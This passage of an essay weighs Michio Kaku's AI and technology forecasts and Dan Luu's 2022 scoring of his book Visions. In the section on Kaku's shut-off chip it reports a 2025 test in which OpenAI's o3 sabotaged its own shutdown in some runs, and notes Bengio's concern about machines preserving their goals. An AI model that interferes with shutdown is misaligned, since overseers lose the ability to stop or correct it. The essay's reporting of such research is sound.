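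Kaku doubted that this would happen so soon. Kurzweil's date depends on computing power continuing to grow exponentially, but Kaku expected Moore's law to fail around 2020. He also argued that speed isn't intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could examine 200 million positions a second but could only play chess. Finally, he saw no proof that a robot could build a robot smarter than itself, which runaway improvement would require.

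Kaku was also struck by how little the experts agreed. He told Big Think about a conference where leading AI researchers predicted that the singularity was anywhere from 20 to 1,000 years away, and some said it would never happen. Given that range, the end of the century was a reasonable guess in 2011, but so were many other dates.

Summaries of the book differ on whether Kaku expected conscious machines by 2100. According to Noguera's *Reading Notes, 9/9*, Kaku speculated that machines generally smarter than people would arrive towards the very end of the century, and believed they would be conscious.

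Kaku is more guarded in his own chapter, where he says that scientists don't agree on what consciousness is or whether a machine could have it. He proposes a definition with three parts: sensing one's surroundings, being aware of oneself, and planning by imagining how the future might go. On this view, consciousness comes in degrees. A hammer scores zero, and a thermostat scores one because it senses the temperature and acts on it.

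By that definition, machines were already slightly conscious in 2011. How far up the scale they will get remains open. Kaku considers something close to human consciousness possible in the last decades of the century but does not predict it. His scale also measures what a system can do, so a thermostat's score of one doesn't show whether it feels warm.

*Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes AI is already conscious. Hinton knows as much as anyone about how these networks learn, but researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, so his expertise is only limited help in judging whether AI has it. Kaku's caution about the concept still seems right.

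### Intelligence without a map of the brain

Some of Kaku's reasons for a late date have held up better than others. The slowdown in chip improvement did not hold AI back much, because developers bought more chips and found better ways to train models.

Kaku's point about speed was correct, and Deep Blue was a good example of it. But he underestimated how much general ability a machine could gain by learning from examples. The same model can now write code, discuss a lease and work on a proof. Building it did not require a connectome, though a defender of Kaku could say that AI did copy the brain in outline, since neural networks are loosely based on biology. The largest complete brain maps in 2026 are still of flies, even though AI systems are already this capable, so the state of brain mapping is a poor guide to when machines will match people.

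Kaku's doubt about self-improvement is harder to assess. Machines already help build their successors by writing most of the code. That falls short of a machine designing a smarter one without people, but it makes his objection weaker than it was in 2011.

Forecasters now mostly discuss much earlier dates than Kaku's. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). He uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking most people can do. Fortune reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects AI to surpass human intelligence by the end of the decade.

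The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil thought full automation was equally likely to come before or after 2040.

These forecasts are about different events, and none is exactly Kurzweil's singularity. Legg and Altman also help run companies that are trying to build such systems, which may make them optimistic. Even so, Erdil's median falls 30 years before Kaku's far future begins. Kaku could still be right if progress stalls or if the last few human abilities prove very hard to automate, but his reasons alone give little basis for confidence in a date near 2100.

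### The ladder and the shut-off chip

Kaku thought the best robots of 2011 were about as intelligent as a slow-witted cockroach. He expected them to reach the level of a mouse over the following decades, then a rat, a cat, a dog and finally a monkey. He thought they would become dangerous at the monkey stage, because a monkey is aware of itself and can have its own plans. He therefore expected people to see the danger coming and have decades to prepare.

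AI has not advanced through the animal levels in this order. A language model can help with a mathematical proof, which no monkey can do, but a robot still can't cross a cluttered garden as well as a mouse. It makes no sense to ask which animal such a system matches. The abilities that could make AI dangerous, such as persuasion and programming, don't require it to move like a dog first, so we can't rely on this sequence for much warning.

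Kaku's first safeguard is a chip in robots' brains "to shut them off if they have murderous thoughts", as he put it in a 2018 Reddit session quoted in Pursuit's *Prominent Futurist Has A Chilling Prediction About Robots*. He had earlier proposed the same thing to Big Think.

An off switch is worth having, but the chip has to recognise a murderous thought, and researchers can read only part of what goes on inside a large network. The idea also assumes one brain in one body, whereas a model in a data centre can run as thousands of copies. The machine could interfere with the switch, too. In 2025 the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down while it was solving maths problems, and in 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown anyway. The test was contrived and did no harm, but it shows that a system can interfere with its own off switch long before it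 has anything like a monkey's self-awareness.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has the same worry on a larger scale. Fortune reports that he thinks machines much smarter than people, with goals of their own to preserve, would be like a competitor to humanity.

Kaku also discusses friendly AI, an idea he takes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Designers would give a machine benevolent goals from the start rather than restrain a hostile one. This is closer to what AI companies now attempt when they train models to behave well. A model that behaves well in tests may still behave badly elsewhere, but the approach doesn't depend on detecting a harmful thought before the machine acts on it.

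His last answer is that people could gradually merge with their machines through implants and other enhancements, which would leave no separate race of robots to compete with. The early signs are medical implants such as Neuralink's, whose first users were people with paralysis who moved a cursor by thinking about it. Neuralink first implanted a device in a person in January 2024, and more than a dozen people had one by the end of 2025.

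Healthy people have less to gain from brain implants than patients do, and they would have to accept surgery to get them. Kaku's Cave Man Principle gives some reason to expect reluctance, since people have an inherited concern for how they look to others and may not want visible hardware, but that concern would hardly apply to a small implant nobody can see. Merging with machines also works as a safeguard only if implants improve as quickly as AI does, and at present they are far behind.

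### Has Kaku changed his mind?

Kaku's later statements show a change in how much attention he gives AI, and much less change in his dates.

In 2018 Kaku was relaxed about superintelligent robots. "That's not going to happen for another hundred years," he said in an interview reported in *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist* (Creighton, 2018). In the same article he repeated the ladder and said that robots might become dangerous and even replace humans near the end of the century, some decades earlier than the first remark implies. He was more worried about drones that could recognise a human form and kill without human approval, a reasonable concern that didn't depend on robots reaching any particular rung of the ladder.

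Five years later, Kaku compared chatbots to tape recorders in an interview with CNN (2023). He also said that public anxiety about AI was misguided and that chatbots would raise productivity. He divided the history of computing into a mechanical stage, a digital stage and a future quantum stage, with no separate stage for AI.

By March 2026, in a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Kaku was calling AI the fourth stage of a scientific revolution that began with steam power, and quantum computing the fifth. This list covers different things from his earlier one, so AI's new place in it may mean less than it seems to. According to a notice on Michio Kaku's website (2026), he called AI a "double-edged sword" in a December 2025 Fox News interview, a less reassuring phrase than he had used for chatbots in 2023.

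Kaku's timetable for robots seems not to have changed. In May 2026 he gave an interview to the podcast The Diary of a CEO. According to *World-Renowned Physicist*, an automated summary of the interview, he still put robots at the level of an insect and still expected them to become dangerous at the level of a monkey. He thought AI would need several decades to become truly creative, and he again favoured merging with it through implants. The summary also mentions a humanoid robot that sorted packages for hours at a time and recharged itself, and adds that no robot could yet go to a supermarket and buy eggs.

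The eggs are a fair test of a robot, and Kaku has good reason to be patient about household machines. But if robots were at the cockroach stage in 2011 and the insect stage in 2026, they made no progress on his own scale in fifteen years. Over the same period, AI went from labelling photographs badly to proving new theorems.

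## Dan Luu's 2022 scoring of Kaku's earlier book

Dan Luu's 2022 review of futurists gives Kaku an accuracy of 3 percent. The figure covers only forecasts in *Visions* (1997), which Luu read from the beginning to somewhere in the middle. He did not score *Physics of the Future*, and nobody seems to have published a comparable scoring of that book.

### How Luu arrived at 3 percent

Luu wanted to know whether people who predict events decades ahead tend to be right. He took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia, to avoid choosing only famous successes or failures, and looked for predictions old enough to judge. He scored each one literally, so a forecast that joined several claims with "and" was correct only if all of them came true. He left out statements that something "may" happen, because they are true whether or not it happens.

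Kaku gave readers reason to judge the predictions in *Visions* strictly. In an excerpt on the bookseller Biblio's site, he says he interviewed more than 150 scientists and found a "rough consensus" about the future. He argues that his predictions are more accurate than those of the past mainly because scientists now know the basic laws behind quantum theory, computers and molecular biology, and so can predict the path of research. He still expects some "embarrassing gaps".

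Luu's score rises from 3 to 6 percent if one forecast that he gave half credit gets full credit. These rounded percentages fit only if he scored 16 to 18 forecasts, probably about 17, and found none fully correct. With so few forecasts, one more correct forecast would add about six percentage points.

If a quarter of Kaku's forecasts were correct, a random sample of 17 would contain one hit or none about 5 percent of the time. If a tenth were correct, this would happen about half the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a high success rate, but it isn't enough to tell a rate of 3 percent from one of 10 percent. The sample also wasn't random, because it came from the front of the book, which deals largely with computers. Several of the forecasts depended on the same assumption about cheap chips.

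Luu acknowledges that he may have missed correct predictions later in the book, but says the overall rate would probably be low even if the rest were full of them. That doesn't follow, because if the unread part contained 17 more forecasts and all were correct, the score would be about 50 percent. Kaku is unlikely to have done that well, but 3 percent is a poor guide to the chapters Luu didn't read.

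### Chips, appliances and raw materials

In *Visions*, Kaku expected a microprocessor to cost ten cents in 2000, one cent in 2010 and a tenth of a cent in 2020, which would make it as cheap as scrap paper. Luu marked this wrong. The cheapest simple processors on sale around 2020 cost about three cents, 30 times Kaku's figure.

According to Physics World, Kaku based the forecast on computer power doubling roughly every two years. By that measure alone, a tenfold fall in price per decade looks cautious. But smaller transistors mainly reduce the cost of the silicon, while the costs of cutting, packaging and testing each chip fall much more slowly. Luu says that in many other forecasts, Kaku relied on processors being nearly free and ignored the cost of everything around them. Luu counted these forecasts as a single miss, which kept Kaku's score from falling further.

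*A Futuristic Look at Science*, published in the Indian magazine *Swarajya* about 20 years after *Visions*, judged the book much more kindly than Luu did. It said Kaku had got many things "spot on", including cheap microprocessors and computers spreading everywhere. The article was judging the direction of change, while Luu was checking the predicted price.

Luu was less literal about household appliances. Kaku had written, "We will speak to our appliances, and they will speak back". Luu marked this as a miss because he thought Kaku implied that talking appliances would be everywhere, but he called the forecast "directionally pretty good". Kaku didn't say in that sentence how common they would be, and by 2020 millions of people were talking to smart speakers. If Luu had counted this forecast as correct, Kaku's score would have been about 9 percent.

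Kaku also expected computer performance to stop improving in or near 2020, when silicon would reach its limits. Further progress would require optical, molecular, DNA or quantum computers. Luu marked both claims wrong, because progress had slowed long before 2020 and did not stop then. He credited Kaku, unlike most of the other futurists he reviewed, with taking the end of Moore's law seriously.

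Kaku's chipmaking forecast was more clearly wrong. He thought manufacturers would have to replace ultraviolet light with X-rays or electron beams to make features smaller than 100 nanometres. They passed that size in the early 2000s with ultraviolet light and, as Luu notes, now use extreme ultraviolet for 5-nanometre processes. A generous judge might give Kaku partial credit because extreme ultraviolet has a wavelength close to that of X-rays, but it entered mass production only around 2019, long after he thought ordinary ultraviolet would fail.

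Kaku's economic forecast was that commodity prices would fall 60 percent between 1997 and 2020. He thought wealth would come increasingly from knowledge, while global trade and electronic markets pushed down the price of raw materials. Luu found that a standard commodity index was higher in 2020 than in 1997. He doesn't mention inflation, and adjusting for it makes Kaku's error a little smaller, but the forecast was still wrong. American consumer prices rose about 60 percent over the period, so a 60 percent fall after inflation would have left the index about 36 percent lower in ordinary dollars.

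The commodity forecast is an early form of the idea Kaku later called intellectual capitalism. McCray objected to the later version because hundreds of thousands of workers still build the physical equipment that cloud computing needs.

### What Luu left unscored

Very little of Luu's list concerns AI. The closest items are the talking appliances and a forecast that the internet would create an "intelligent planet". Kaku did write about self-driving cars in *Visions*, with dates of 2010 and 2020, but he said only what "may" happen, so Luu didn't score those forecasts.

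Luu's scoring also leaves out robots and jobs. According to a contents list on a Rollins College website, *Visions* discusses which jobs will flourish, which industries will change or die, and the dangers of self-aware robots between pages 118 and 134, less than a third of the way through a 416-page paperback. Either Luu stopped before those pages or he found nothing in them definite enough to score.

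By leaving out hedged forecasts, Luu also removed some that turned out well. In a passage on Goodreads' *Visions Quotes*, Kaku writes that by 2020 flat screens "will likely come in a variety of forms", including wristwatch screens, and may be added to eyeglasses. He expected them eventually to appear on the backs of airplane seats, in elevators and on billboards. Most of this had happened by 2020. Luu treats both "likely" and "may" as unfalsifiable, but forecasts that use "likely" can be scored as a group. A forecaster who calls 20 things likely and gets three right has done badly. The same test doesn't work for "may", because it doesn't imply how many of the 20 should happen.

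### Luu's explanation and comparison scores

Luu thinks Kaku relied on a few big ideas and knew too little about particular fields. In his view, Kaku treated "quantum", computers and biotechnology as solutions to almost everything and assumed that they would keep progressing exponentially. The chip forecasts support the claim that Kaku knew too little. An engineer could have told him that packaging costs would not fall the way transistor sizes did, and Luu recalls that undergraduate courses around 2000 already taught that chip progress was running into trouble.

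Luu's account of the "quantum" error is less convincing. He says Kaku expected microprocessors to become obsolete because they weren't "quantum", while fibre optics would survive because lasers were. But in the Biblio excerpt, Kaku describes both the transistor and the laser as quantum mechanical devices. Luu also says that Kaku called Ray Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous". In the excerpt, that word refers to science fiction writers, and Kaku doesn't mention Kurzweil in the passage. Neither mistake changes a verdict on a forecast, but they make Luu a less reliable source for what Kaku believed.

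Using the same strict approach, Luu gave Kurzweil 7 percent, with four hits out of 59. Patrick Dixon, author of the 1998 book *Futurewise*, got 10 percent. The gap between Kaku and Kurzweil is too small to mean anything, since one more hit would have put Kaku ahead.

The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50 percent on nine predictions made in 2004. The gap between his score and Kaku's is large enough to matter, but the comparison favours Yegge because he was forecasting his own industry, mostly five to ten years ahead, and Luu chose him from memory for his good record. Luu argues, however, that futurists also do badly on near-term predictions.

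Luu also estimated that Yegge would score seven or eight out of nine with credit for getting the direction right. He didn't do this for Kaku, but his comments allow a rough estimate. He praised the direction of two of Kaku's forecasts, the one about talking appliances and another about smart homes, cars, clothes and money. Counting both as hits, and giving full credit to the forecast that Luu gave half credit, would bring Kaku to three out of 17, or 18 percent, compared with 78 to 89 percent for Yegge.

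### The case for looser scoring

Earlier in 2022, Holden Karnofsky had judged long-range forecasting more favourably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had asked Arb Research to score the nonfiction predictions of three science fiction writers. Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), sorted the predictions into right, wrong, and a middle group of ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky left out the middle group when calculating hit rates for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

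| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if the middle group counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky's defence is that overconfidence and ignorance are different faults. Someone who states everything as certain and is right half the time looks foolish, but can still be useful if the forecasts weren't obvious. Arb therefore also rated how difficult each prediction was. On the difficult ones, Asimov was right 48 percent of the time, Clarke 58 percent and Heinlein 6 percent. Luu didn't rate the difficulty of Kaku's predictions, so Kaku's score doesn't show whether he failed at hard questions or easy ones.

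Luu replied that a near miss is still a miss and that Karnofsky was rounding up. Even counting the whole middle group in the table as wrong lowers the rates by only four to nine points, so the disagreement seems to matter little. Luu accepts that the three writers would still score well above his futurists.

Luu's other objection is stronger. Arb had found that most of the predictions were vague and that almost none gave both a year and a measurable result. Arb also marked as right a statement that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the fullest, which Luu would not have scored. Asimov's 44 percent and Kaku's 3 percent therefore come from very different tests, and the gap between them doesn't show who forecast better.

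*Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating everything short of "true" as false. In its example, someone predicts in 1960 that an unlikely event will happen in 2010, and it happens in 2011. That forecast is technically wrong, but it is far better than one that named 1965 for something that still hasn't happened.

The same reply reexamines a project in which volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Only three predictions had an average grade that rounded to "true", but "true" was the most common grade for 14. Kurzweil's success rate was therefore 3 percent or 13 percent, depending on how one combines the votes.

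One commenter there was annoyed that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain while refusing to grade forecasts that expressed uncertainty. On reflection, the commenter decided, probably rightly, that a bare "may" is worse than a firm prediction or a probability, because both of those can be scored.

Judges can also disagree about the same forecast. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had an AI model extract and score Asimov's predictions from a newspaper article. Of the ten that matched predictions in Arb's list, seven got the same score. Ten is a small sample, but such disagreement could easily change a result based on 17 forecasts and one judge. Richard Albright's assessment of 100 forecasts from the 1967 book *The Year 2000* was better designed. According to Open Philanthropy, eight experts from a range of scientific fields judged the forecasts independently on a five-point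 scale. Karnofsky reports that about 45 percent were judged accurate.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Linch (2022) presented Luu's review as evidence against current attempts to predict the distant future. One reader replied that the poor record of past forecasters should hardly affect trust in a particular forecast if people can judge its reasoning directly. This is a fair point about Kaku, who usually gives his reasons, but it is less helpful to readers who know too little about chip factories to see what is wrong with the scrap-paper forecast.

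### What carries over to the 2011 book

The 3 percent figure doesn't apply to Physics of the Future, because that book makes different forecasts and Luu's list includes almost nothing about robots and jobs, which matter most here. Kaku's 2011 dates for driverless cars were also specific enough to check, unlike his 1997 dates.

Kaku used much the same method for *Physics of the Future*, but with twice as many interviews. If that method produced basic errors about the price and manufacture of chips in 1997, more interviews aren't much reassurance. He did correct some details. By 2011 he no longer expected ultraviolet light to fail so early in chipmaking, and he described a gradual end to Moore's law instead of a sudden stop.

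Kaku postponed his forecast of chips as cheap as scrap paper. In 1997 he had expected them to cost about a penny by 2010, but in *A Scientist Predicts the Future* (2014), a repost of the newspaper essay that McCray criticised, he wrote that they would reach that price "in a decade or so".
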